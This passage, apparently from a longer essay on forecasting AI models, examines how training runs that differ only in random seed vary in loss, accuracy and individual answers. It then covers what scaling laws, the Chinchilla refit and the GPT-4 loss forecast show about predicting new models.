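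Nobody can copy the Earth, but Vincze, Borcia and Harlander (2017), in *Temperature fluctuations in a changing climate*, analysed nine runs of a small physical model of its climate under practically identical forcing. The model was a ring-shaped tank of water on a turntable, with a warm outer wall for the equator and a cold inner wall for the pole. Each rotation, or "day", took three seconds. After about 2,600 rotations, they switched off the cooling and kept recording as the pole gradually warmed.

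In one run, the temperature fluctuations seemed to weaken after the change, and in another they seemed to strengthen slightly, though neither trend was statistically significant. But the spread between the nine runs grew by about 6.5%, which was significant. Someone with a record of only one run could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the effect of the warming. Vincze and colleagues note that Earth also provides only one record.

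Parallel realisations can also describe outcomes that fall into separate groups. *The Snowball Earth transition in a climate model with drifting parameters* (2019) studies a simulated planet that can freeze over. In a single realisation, chance determines whether the planet can return to a warm climate, but the ensemble gives the probability of a return.

### Where a frontier model belongs

Statisticians use the term *exchangeability* for the condition that lets past cases stand in for a new one. A set of results is exchangeable if every reordering of them is equally probable. For two runs, this means

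P(q₁ = a, q₂ = b) = P(q₁ = b, q₂ = a)

so that it makes no difference which run came first. Runs of one recipe with freshly drawn seeds satisfy this condition. If a new run is exchangeable with n earlier runs, and there are no ties, it has a probability of 1/(n + 1) of being the best of them all. The tenth run has one chance in ten of setting a record.

Successive frontier models don't behave like this. A company that expected only a one-in-ten chance of beating its previous nine models would be unlikely to pay for a tenth. The order of the models is informative because each one is usually trained with a better recipe and more computing power than the last.

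Selection can also destroy exchangeability within a single recipe. If a developer trains ten models and releases the best one, the released model is probably better than a new run would be. A published model may also score above average by chance, even when nobody selected it. *ResNet strikes back* (2021) reports a hundred further runs of a recipe for classifying pictures. Their average accuracy was 79.72%, about 0.13 percentage points below the main published model's.

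A frontier model is usually the only run of its recipe. Even the developer may be unable to draw a second model from the same population, because a long run can include decisions that nobody wrote down in advance, such as returning to an earlier saved version after a sudden rise in the loss. To estimate the probability that the model will have some property, a forecaster needs a *reference class*, a set of similar cases in which the property has a known frequency. The forecaster therefore has to use a wider class than runs of the same recipe, such as the developer's smaller models or rivals' models of about the same size, and different classes can give different probabilities.

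van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, provide a good example. They studied ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and stopped there because larger models would have cost too much. Two of the fifty runs were outliers, with sudden spikes in their loss, and both had 410 million weights. What is the chance that a run with a billion weights would go wrong in the same way? The frequency is 4% among all fifty runs and 20% among the ten largest. If the problem becomes more common with size, the answer could be higher than either. If the developer of the larger model changes the recipe to prevent spikes, it could be close to zero.

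A forecaster may have good reasons to prefer one of these classes, such as a theory of what causes the spikes, but those reasons have to come from outside the sample. Runs of one recipe that differ only in their random seeds are comparable with each other, but not necessarily with a larger model trained with a different recipe.

### Estimating the spread from a few runs

Even for a well-defined population, researchers rarely have many runs. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) and *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) both use single runs for their main experiments because of the cost. Comparing two recipes with one run each assumes that a repeated run would give the same score. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) concedes that its own earlier comparisons made this assumption. When it repeated the training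 with new seeds, the variation between runs was about twice as large as the error bar usually quoted for such scores.

A few runs can give a fair estimate of an average, but they give a poor estimate of the spread. If the results follow a bell curve, the relative error of a standard deviation estimated from n runs is roughly

1/√(2(n − 1))

The estimated variance has a relative error of √(2/(n − 1)). Taking a square root halves a small relative error, so the error in the estimated standard deviation is about 50% for three runs, 35% for five, 24% for ten and 10% for 51. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) recommends at least five seeds for small and medium experiments and at least three for expensive ones. This is a reasonable precaution against being misled by one lucky run, but it leaves the spread of the population very uncertain.

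*Synthetic Pre-pretraining* includes one setting with three seeds, which scored 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. The estimated standard deviation is 0.25 points, but with only three runs, its 95% confidence interval extends from 0.13 to about 1.6.

A small difference between two spreads means little when each is estimated from only a few runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the standard deviation of loss across five runs in each of three setups. It was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Each estimate has an error of around 35%, so the differences are too small to show which source of randomness matters more.

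One remedy is to pool runs from different recipes. Sengupta had only two runs for most of his recipes, so he combined the differences within all the pairs with five runs of one other recipe. His pooled estimate has an error of about 16%, which makes it about as precise as an estimate from twenty runs of a single recipe. The method assumes that all the recipes have the same spread, and he acknowledges that two runs give little information about the full distribution of any one recipe. His earlier estimate, made without repeated runs, was nearly six times too large. He had inferred the noise from the differences between recipes, assuming that most of his changes had no effect.

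*Metadata Conditioning* saves compute by branching one run instead of training separate ones. It takes a model with 1.6 billion weights at the point where 90% of the training is complete and finishes the training three times on different data. The average scores had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. But the three branches share most of their training, so this figure leaves out one term in the law of total variance, the variance between runs that were separate from the beginning.

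The error formula also underestimates the error when the distribution is not a bell curve. If the recipe in *Through the Looking Glass* has a true failure rate of three in eight, three runs would all succeed about a quarter of the time. Their perplexities would then be close together, and the estimated spread would not reflect the recipe's failures.

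## Stable averages and unstable individual answers

Three or five runs give a poor estimate of spread, but small networks take little enough compute to train by the thousand. They are therefore the best place to test the third premise, that some statistics of a population of models are stable. For *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Keller Jordan trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 4, 16 or 64 epochs, with 60,000 runs at each length. Runs of the same length differed only in the seed. He also tested 60,000 untrained networks.

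| Epochs of training | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Gap between best and worst run (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.87 | 13.2 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 1.7 |
| 64 | 0.15 | 1.4 |

Longer training made the runs more alike, but the best and worst of the 64-epoch networks still differed by 1.4 percentage points in accuracy. For most of CIFAR-10's history as a benchmark, the two best published methods differed by less than one point, so the effect of a lucky random seed could be mistaken for a better method.

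To test whether the lucky networks were really better, Jordan split the 10,000 test pictures into two halves and compared each network's accuracy on the two. After 4 epochs, networks that did well on the first half tended to do well on the second. After 64 epochs this link had almost disappeared. The top quarter of networks on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points, and the best network on the first half was no better than average on the second. A developer who trained this network many times and kept the best one would gain practically nothing on new pictures.

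### Independent errors

Let e_i be the share of runs that get test picture i wrong. For any single run, the picture is then like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with probability e_i, and the variance of that toss is e_i(1 − e_i). A run's error rate on a test of n pictures is the average of n such tosses, one for each picture.

The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus a term for every pair of tosses that tend to come out the same way. Suppose there are no such pairs, so that a mistake on one picture makes a mistake on another neither more nor less likely. The extra terms are then zero. Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves

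Var(test error) = (1/n²) × Σ e_i(1 − e_i)

Pictures that every run gets right, or that every run gets wrong, add nothing to the variance between runs. Suppose a test has 9,000 pictures that every run gets right and 1,000 that each run has an even chance of getting right. Average accuracy is 95%. Each of the 1,000 adds 0.25 to the variance of the number correct, so the variance of accuracy is 250/10,000², and the standard deviation is 0.16 percentage points. That is close to what Jordan measured, although the networks in this example are all equally good.

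His real networks came just as close after 64 epochs of training. From the error rates of the individual pictures, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the actual figure was 0.149. After 4 epochs it predicts 0.22 points, but the actual figure was 0.56, so a briefly trained network's mistakes on different pictures are correlated.

Jordan also checked directly whether errors on pairs of pictures are independent. Of the 60,000 networks trained for 64 epochs, 36.2% recognised one picture and 60.7% recognised another. If the errors are independent, 0.362 × 0.607, or 21.97%, should recognise both. The actual number was 13,103 networks, or 21.83%. The shortfall is about 80 networks, and chance alone would typically produce a discrepancy of nearly 60. Among the roughly 50 million possible pairs of test pictures, only five differed from the prediction by more than two percentage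 points.

The gap between 0.149 and 0.145 gives an estimate of how much the networks differ in quality, meaning their accuracy on an unlimited supply of pictures of the same kind. Jordan proved that subtracting the formula's variance from the observed variance, then multiplying by n/(n − 1), gives an unbiased estimate of the variance in quality. With the rounded figures, 0.149² − 0.145² is about 0.0012, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.034 points. Jordan reports 0.033. The variance in quality is about twenty times smaller than the variance on the test set. For the 4-epoch networks, the same calculation gives 0.52 points, so most of their variation came from differences in quality.

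He found much the same in a thousand larger networks trained on ImageNet, a big collection of photographs. Their test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.118 points, but he estimated that the standard deviation of their true quality was again only 0.034 points.

### Why equally good networks disagree

Training produces networks of nearly equal quality that disagree about many pictures. Jordan traces this to a regularity that Jiang and colleagues reported in 2021. The population of runs is *calibrated*, which means that the share of runs that choose a label matches the probability that the label is right. For example, of all the pictures that about a third of the runs label "cat", about a third really are cats.

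For a task with two labels, calibration fixes the amount of variation exactly. Suppose a share q of the runs calls each picture in some group a cat, and a share q of the group are cats. A run can be wrong by calling something else a cat, which happens in q(1 − q) of cases, or by missing a cat, which happens in (1 − q)q of cases. The error rate is 2q(1 − q). The variance of a run's answer to any one of these pictures is q(1 − q), which is exactly half the error rate. If true quality hardly varies between runs, then over a whole test

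Var(test error) ≈ average error / 2n

An average error of 5% on 10,000 pictures implies a standard deviation of 0.16 points, which can be calculated without repeating a training run. Jordan tested the formula on all 511 ways of dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups, and its predictions accounted for 99.6% of the differences in variation between the tasks. For more than two labels, he could prove only a lower limit on the variance, equal to the average error divided by the product of the number of pictures and the number of labels. For the original ten-class task, this gives a standard deviation of at least about 0.075 points, half of what he observed.

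Calibration also implies that two runs disagree about as often as each is wrong. Jordan's networks trained for 128 epochs with different seeds gave different labels to 5.19% of the test pictures, which is close to the 5.58% error rate of the 64-epoch networks. So any two of these networks disagree on about one picture in twenty, even though their quality is stable to a few hundredths of a percentage point.

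### Where runs really do differ

The first of Jordan's two exceptions is unstable training. He fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT a thousand times each on a small task with two possible answers. For the smaller BERT, the standard deviation between runs was 0.80 points in test-set accuracy but only an estimated 0.21 points in true quality. For the larger one, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all the variation came from real differences in quality, and individual runs could be more than 15 points apart. Earlier researchers had recommended fine-tuning the larger BERT many times and keeping the best result. Jordan's figures support this, but doing the same with the smaller BERT mostly selects runs that were lucky on the test set.

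An ordinary training recipe can also become slightly unstable without anyone noticing. When Jordan doubled the learning rate of his CIFAR-10 recipe from its best value, the standard deviation between runs on the test set rose from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated variance in true quality rose fivefold. He conjectures that the best learning rate is generally the largest one that does not make some runs truly better than others.

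The other exception concerns *out-of-distribution* inputs, which differ in kind from the training data. Jordan tested his thousand ImageNet networks on several other sets of pictures. The estimated standard deviation in true accuracy was 0.071 percentage points on new photographs chosen to resemble the original ones, 0.257 on a set of sketches, and about 0.18 on two other unfamiliar sets. With a standard deviation of 0.257, fifty runs will typically include two whose accuracy on sketches differs by more than a point, even though they are almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs.

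No seed was better at unfamiliar material in general. A network's accuracy on sketches was essentially unrelated to its accuracy on ObjectNet, another of the unfamiliar sets, and weakly related to its accuracy on a set that itself contains many sketch-like images. Jordan calls the cause unknown, but notes that his results fit a theory, developed for a much simpler kind of model, that the starting weights influence behaviour more where the training data leave the right behaviour open. If that is correct, the stability of averages depends on both the recipe and the kind of question, so a recipe that looks very stable in one test may not be stable in the next.

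Recipes with the same average accuracy can also differ in how much their runs vary. Jordan weakened his CIFAR-10 training in two ways, separately removing 80% of the pictures and leaving out the random alterations to them. Each change lowered average accuracy to 87.5%, but the variance between runs was three and a half times larger without the alterations than with fewer pictures.

### Fifty language models

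Jordan's main networks were trained on 64 passes through their data. A language model is often trained on about one pass, so its averages may not be equally stable. The fifty runs that van der Wal and colleagues studied are a good test of this. Each model was trained on about 300 billion *tokens* (words or word fragments) in 143,000 steps, roughly one pass through the collection. The ten runs at each size differed in their starting weights and in how the documents were mixed.

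Models of the same size trained from different seeds had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests. Some of this consistency is trivial, because on four of the eight tests even the largest models did no better than guessing. But accuracy was also consistent on the other four, where models of every size beat chance.

Agreement on individual answers was much weaker. Van der Wal and colleagues measured it with *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

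κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and c is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. By the end of training, kappa between runs was about 0.5. If there are four options and the models choose each equally often, c is 0.25. A kappa of 0.5 then means that p is 0.625, so two runs give different answers to more than a third of the questions.

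Agreement had been higher earlier in training. It reached about 0.7 near step 1,000, when the models were only beginning to do better than chance, and fell to 0.5 by step 10,000. Runs of one recipe can therefore become less alike while they all improve. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models at first gave the same crude wrong answers.

The models' scores on tests of gender bias varied more from seed to seed than their accuracy did. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to small, unreliable tests rather than real differences in bias. They may be right, but they did not apply Jordan's method of separating test noise from true variation, which could settle the question.

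Van der Wal and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity with *probes*. A probe is a small classifier used to predict a linguistic fact about a word from the model's representation of it, meaning the pattern of internal activity that encodes the word. They used seven tasks, including identifying parts of speech, names, sentiment and which expressions refer to the same thing. The probes did about equally well on every seed. Their scores began to rise around step 1,000 and mostly settled around step 10,000, and the curves had nearly the same shape at every model size, with an average correlation of 0.99 between sizes. So the runs seem to acquire the same linguistic information on the same schedule, even though they later answer many questions differently. The probe results cannot show whether each run encodes the information in the same way.

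The two exceptions to this consistency were the large models with loss spikes mentioned earlier. Van der Wal and colleagues found them by looking for models whose accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size.

The problems in the two outlier runs appeared in the weights before they affected the scores. Van der Wal and colleagues summarised each saved version of a model by statistics such as the overall size and variance of its weights, and used an algorithm to sort the versions into five states. Normal runs went through the states in order, but the two outliers entered one state too early and later returned to states they had already left. An algorithm fitted only to smaller models could also identify the outliers, except when it was fitted to the smallest size. A close fit is not strong evidence, however, because there were only ten runs and two of them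 were extreme. The method would also have been little use as a warning, since it needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict the final score reliably.

### How runs diverge and converge again

Multiple-choice answers are a coarse measure, because a model can change its probabilities a great deal without changing its first choice. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full probabilities that these same models assign to the next token. They used five of the ten seeds at each size. For two models that give a token w the probabilities p(w) and p′(w), their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

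KL = Σ p(w) × log [p(w) / p′(w)]

summed over all possible tokens. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as they differ.

Fehlauer and colleagues found four phases, which the smaller and larger models entered at about the same steps. Until about step 16, all the models spread their probability almost evenly over the vocabulary, and little changed. Between steps 16 and 256, the runs quickly became more alike as they learned how common each word is, without yet using the context. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they started to use the context, each in its own way, and diverged sharply. After step 2,000, they slowly became more alike again.

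The loss fell throughout, even while the divergence between runs was rising. Suppose, for example, that the right word is A and that two models at first give a probability of 25% to each of four words. Each has a loss of 1.39, and the divergence between them is zero. Later, one model gives 40% to A and 50% to B, and the other gives 40% to A and 50% to C, with 5% for each remaining word. Both losses have fallen to 0.92, but the divergence has risen to about 1.04 because the models now favor different wrong words.

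Larger models converged faster in the last phase. The smallest hardly converged, and finished about as far apart as they had been before training. One of the two outliers was among the five models of the largest size, which should have made that size look less consistent, so the advantage of size may be somewhat greater than measured. But the largest models had only 410 million weights, so these results don't show that runs of a frontier model would end up nearly identical.

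The average over all words hides large differences between kinds of words, because a loss averaged over ordinary text gives most of its weight to common words. Common words and function words, such as articles and pronouns, ended training with similar probabilities in every run. Nouns, verbs and adjectives varied more. Rare words varied most, and the trained models differed more on them than the untrained models did. Names and technical terms tend to be rare words and often carry the information a reader wants, so stable averages don't make models interchangeable.

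Fehlauer and colleagues measured all this on only 4,662 tokens of English text. They warn that the learning rate was still warming up during the early phases, which may have affected those phases. The pattern broadly recurred when they tested the models on choosing between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They again saw runs move apart and then slowly converge in a different family of language models, although that family had no saved versions from before step 20,000.

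### Scores that vary a lot

The best evidence against the third premise comes from larger language models. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained a model of 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens with eight different seeds. Scores varied by up to 4 points on LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage), by 3 points on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), and by 1 to 3 points on other tests of this type. They varied more when the model had to write out an answer: by 9 points on one test of retrieving facts from documents, 8 on another, and 3 to 5 on the rest. Scores still varied substantially when the order of the data was fixed and only the starting weights changed.

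Allen-Zhu uses these results to argue that researchers should compare designs on artificial tasks, since ordinary training at this scale is too noisy to show small differences. The noise is hard to explain as luck on a finite test. If errors are independent, the variance of the fraction correct on n questions is at most 1/(4n), which occurs when the model has an even chance of getting each question right. On a test of 5,000 questions, about the size of LAMBADA, the standard deviation is at most 0.71 points, and at that maximum eight runs would differ by about 2 points from best to worst. A swing of 4 points suggests that some of these models really were better at the task. So do swings of 8 or 9 points, unless those tests had only a few hundred questions.

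Jordan's second exception may apply here. Most benchmarks do not look much like the web text on which the models trained, so good performance requires behaviour that the training data only partly determine. HellaSwag scores and perplexity on encyclopedia text were both relatively stable across Allen-Zhu's eight seeds, and HellaSwag scores also fluctuated little for Heineman and colleagues. Size alone doesn't make models noisy. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, models with three billion weights trained from three different seeds scored within half a point of one another.

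Fine-tuning can produce even wider swings. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, a company preprint from August 2026, reports three fine-tuning runs, differing only in their seed, that taught a model to reason in Greek. The runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a test of mathematics, common sense and logic. The 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest scores was larger than any effect of data or recipe the researchers had measured.

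The weak run lost much of its score in two ways. It omitted the requested final answer line in 41% of its responses, against 10% and 3% for the other two runs, and it scored 35.6 on logic, against 56.2 and 54.0. The logic questions require the model to judge whether a statement is true, false or unknown, and the researchers found that changing the seed could make it favour "unknown" over "true". In one case the share of true statements it recognised fell from 84.7% to 17.3%, with no change on the other statements. The researchers interpret this as a change in the model's default answer, not in its ability to reason. The outcomes might form two separate clusters, but three runs are too few to tell.

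In all three runs the model reasoned almost entirely in Greek, which was the purpose of the fine-tuning. A forecaster who knew the recipe could have predicted with some confidence that the model would do so again in the next run, but could have predicted the model's accuracy only to within several points.

### What makes an average stable

The Greek runs and Jordan's picture classifiers are near opposite ends of one scale. Write v for the average variance of a run's answer to a single question, and c for the average covariance between its answers to two different questions, which measures how far they go right and wrong together. Without assuming independence, the expected variance of a test score is

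Var(test score) = v/n + (1 − 1/n) × c

A longer test shrinks v/n, the part due to luck on individual questions, but doesn't change c, which equals the variance in true quality.

Even a very small c can account for most of the variance in the test score. Suppose v is 0.1 and the test has 10,000 questions. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the score is 0.32 points. If the answers to any two questions have a correlation of 1%, c is 0.001 and the standard deviation is ten times larger, about 3.2 points. Jordan's figures imply an average correlation of roughly five in a million for fully trained CIFAR-10 networks. In the Greek model, changing one default altered the answers to a whole class of logic questions at once, so those answers had a large covariance.

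An average over answers is therefore stable if it covers many questions and no single accident of training affects a large share of them. Loss on ordinary text meets both conditions unless a run goes badly wrong, because it covers a huge number of tokens, most of them common words that models learn in every run. Accuracy on a long test that resembles the training data usually meets them too. Scores are less dependable on short tests, on unfamiliar material and after an unstable fine-tune. They are also less dependable when many questions need the same skill or reflect the same habit, which may well be true of a test of safety behaviour.

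Researchers can estimate the average over many runs even when single runs vary widely, provided they can afford enough runs. A range of 4 points among eight runs corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the average of Allen-Zhu's eight LAMBADA scores is probably within about half a point of the population's true average. Smaller effects take more runs to detect. Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, calculates that confirming an improvement of 0.02 points takes about 133 runs if the standard deviation is 0.14. At 3.29 seconds per run, that is a little over seven minutes of computing. The researchers who fine-tuned the Greek model could not afford the roughly 11 runs per recipe needed to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 points, or the roughly 40 needed for an effect of 3.2 points.

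Answers that vary from run to run still occur at a stable rate. In Jordan's 60,000 runs, 36.2% of networks recognised the harder of his two pictures, with a standard error of 0.2 points. A second set of 60,000 runs would almost certainly give a figure between 35.6% and 36.8%.

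## What scaling laws show about repeated runs

A forecaster who has measured a statistic for one recipe still has to predict it for the next. The fourth premise is that such statistics change in a regular way from recipe to recipe. The best evidence for this comes from *scaling laws*, fitted formulas that give the loss, or another measure, as a function of model size, data or compute (the total amount of calculation in training).

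Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a language model's loss falls roughly as compute to the power −0.05, so ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. Other groups have since fitted curves to their own models, and nearly all of them found an exponent close to −0.05 when they used this simple kind of curve, according to a survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026).

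### A worked prediction

A pure power law can't hold forever, because it would eventually bring the loss down to zero, and nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used a formula with a floor:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which would give every possible next token its true probability but could not foresee which one will come. A/N^a is the extra loss due to the network's limited size. B/D^b is the extra loss due to training on limited data for a limited number of steps. The exponents a and b determine how fast these extra losses shrink as N and D grow. If a is 0.34, doubling the number of weights reduces A/N^a by about a fifth.

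Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion weights, and published the constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. They also trained a much larger model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28

which is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94.

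Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) showed in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the constants were wrong. They recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and fitted the formula again, which gave E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. With these constants, the formula gives a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla. The original fit was off because the fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values and because Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28. Without the rounding, the original constants give a loss of 1.92.

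The gap between the two sets of constants grows beyond 0.05 for larger models. For a trillion weights and 20 trillion tokens, the unrounded original constants give a loss of 1.79 and the corrected ones give 1.88. The original fit also implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per weight at Chinchilla's scale, while the corrected fit implies about 20, the ratio Chinchilla used.

The early stop had also made the original fit look far too certain. Hoffmann and colleagues reported a range of only 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that sets how fast the best model size grows with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered the points from the chart again and found a range more than forty times as wide as the original.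 The best-fitting exponent is still about 0.5, which supports the main conclusion that model size and data should grow at roughly the same rate.

### The forecast of GPT-4's loss

The best-known successful forecast appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a curve with a floor to the losses of small models trained by the same methods as GPT-4, using at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without looking at partial results, the company very accurately predicted the model's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code.

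This supports the fourth premise. The curve estimates the average loss of the runs that a recipe could produce, and GPT-4 was only one of those runs. If loss varied widely from run to run, a correct forecast of the average would probably have been wrong about GPT-4's loss. One success could be luck, but it suggests that for loss, unlike most of the quantities in this comparison, forecasters can predict both the average (the climate) and a single run (the weather).

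### What a smooth curve implies about repeated runs

Researchers usually fit a scaling law to a single training run for each combination of model size and amount of data. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), for example, used the seed 42 for every training run, although it repeated the curve fitting with 30 different seeds.

Single runs can still reveal something about across-run variance, because luck moves each run's point off the curve. Write s for the standard deviation of loss between runs of one recipe, m for the typical error of the curve itself, and r for the typical distance between the points and the curve. If the two kinds of error are independent,

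r² = m² + s²

so s can't be larger than r. If twenty models of different sizes typically lie 0.01 from a smooth curve, then repeated runs of one of them should have a standard deviation of about 0.01 at most.

This bound is reliable only if the fit has many more points than adjustable constants, because a curve with five constants will pass close to six points whatever they are. Using the same seed for every run can also hide variance. If a data order happens to be lucky at every size, it lowers the whole curve and adds no scatter.

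A smooth curve is even less informative about rare failures. Besiroglu and colleagues left five models with unusually high losses out of their main fit, and Hoffmann and colleagues chose a fitting method that gives outliers little weight. Both are sensible ways to find the trend among runs that go well. A small sample may also contain no failures to begin with. If 5% of runs fail, twenty single runs will include no failures about 36% of the time.

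Where researchers have repeated runs, the loss has varied little. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports five runs of a model with 50 million weights, whose losses had a standard deviation of 0.0027 at the best settings. *Straight to Zero* (2025) describes five runs at each of many settings for a model with 111 million weights. The losses were very close except when developers used the highest learning rate and held it constant throughout training. The loss then sometimes spiked, and some runs never fully recovered.

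These differences between seeds are much smaller than the gap of 0.05 between the two sets of constants for Chinchilla, so a forecaster of loss should worry more about the curve than about the seed. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that Hoffmann's formula describes the original data well when fitted to all of it. When the formula was fitted only to runs that used less compute, its predictions for runs that used more became worse as the gap in compute widened. Meteorologists would call this model error, which comes from a wrong forecasting model rather than from wrong starting values.

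Runs that fall on a smooth loss curve can still vary widely in properties that the curve doesn't plot. Suppose that half the runs of a recipe produce a model with a bad habit, which raises the loss by 2 on one token in 10,000 and leaves the loss on other tokens unchanged. The two groups then differ in average loss by only 0.0002, less than a tenth of the standard deviation between the OpenEuroLLM runs. The curve would look equally smooth whether all, half or none of the models had the habit.

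Real models show the same problem on a larger scale. Allen-Zhu, reporting his eight runs, warns that perplexity alone is an unreliable indicator of what a model can do. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, three runs with nearly equal average scores differed by 1.6 points on a test of grammar. The study tested whether a first stage of training on artificial data would improve that score. This stage lowered the score by 0.3 points with one seed and raised it by 0.9 with another.

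### Loss curves with a common shape

Some of the regularity extends to the whole course of training. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, trained models with 10 million to 80 million weights on small pictures and on records of chess games, using five seeds to estimate the average loss at each size. Each size had its own training length, chosen to give the lowest loss for the compute. They then rescaled every loss curve:

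ℓ(x) = [L(x) − L₀] / [L(1) − L₀]

Here x is the fraction of training completed, L₀ is the estimated floor, and L(1) is the final loss of that run. After this rescaling, the curves for all sizes nearly coincided.

The reason is easiest to see with a constant learning rate, where the loss above the floor is roughly t^−μ + p^−ν for t tokens and p weights, in suitable units. The best training length T balances the two terms, so that T^−μ = r × p^−ν, with r = ν/μ. After a fraction x of the training, the first term is x^−μ × r × p^−ν. Every term in ℓ(x) now contains the factor p^−ν, which cancels:

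ℓ(x) = (r x^−μ + 1) / (r + 1)

The size of the model has disappeared from the formula.

When the learning rate fell to zero by the end of training, the match became even closer. For up to the last half of training, rescaled curves from different sizes and seeds differed less than the unscaled losses of repeated runs at one size. Qiu and colleagues divided each curve by its own final value, which cancels much of that run's random deviation from the average. For example, if a run's loss above the floor is 2% higher than average halfway through and 1.5% higher at the end, its rescaled curve is only about 0.5% too high at the halfway point. If they had divided by the average final loss, the advantage would have vanished. Their result therefore concerns the path a run takes to its final loss, and does not mean that they could predict the final loss itself more precisely than the noise between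 seeds allows.

The common shape disappeared when every width of network used the same learning rate, or when the training data grew too quickly with size. At the smaller sizes, the wrong learning rate disturbed the rescaled curves even though the final losses hardly changed. A recipe therefore has to include a rule for changing some settings as the model grows, and the fourth premise may fail if that rule is poor.

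### From loss to test scores

Most people who use AI forecasts care about what a model can do, and use its loss only to predict that. Forecasters often predict the loss from the compute, then the test score from the loss. The second step is much less reliable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, scores fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly, fluctuated heavily or showed no trend as the loss improved.

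Small choices in the experiment could also change the trend. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two text collections by their scores on a conversational question-answering test. Which collection looked better at a given loss depended on whether the researchers measured the loss on web text or computer code. On a common-sense test, scores rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in another, which offered more answer choices.

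Some of these failures count more than others against the fourth premise. A jagged line through single runs could mean that the population's average changes irregularly, or that the average changes smoothly and the runs vary a lot around it. A sudden jump can also come from two clusters of runs whose proportions change with size. Only repeated runs can distinguish these cases. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) repeated its curve fitting with three seeds for models of up to 233 million weights. The accuracy of the fits barely changed on most tests, especially those of knowledge, but was lower and more variable on a test that required reasoning.

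The link between loss and ability is stronger when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of what can be learned about large models from small ones, describes evidence that loss on the same data corresponds to capability even when size, architecture and settings change. Similarly, *LLMs on the Line* (2025) reports that changing the training data substantially altered how losses on different texts relate to one another, while changing the architecture had little effect. But the correspondence between loss and capability can only be approximate, given how much Allen-Zhu's scores varied between seeds.

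OpenAI partly succeeded in forecasting ability directly. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI predicted its results on a set of programming problems from models that used at most a thousandth of the compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. On another task, Hindsight Neglect, accuracy had fallen as earlier models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from those models would have predicted the wrong direction.

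### Reinforcement learning

Developers now put much of their compute into *reinforcement learning*. In the version relevant here, a model attempts many problems, a program checks its answers, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe the share of correct answers, R, with an S-shaped curve:

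R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_half/C)^k)

R₀ is the share at the start, R_max is the ceiling, C_half is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and k controls how steep the curve is.

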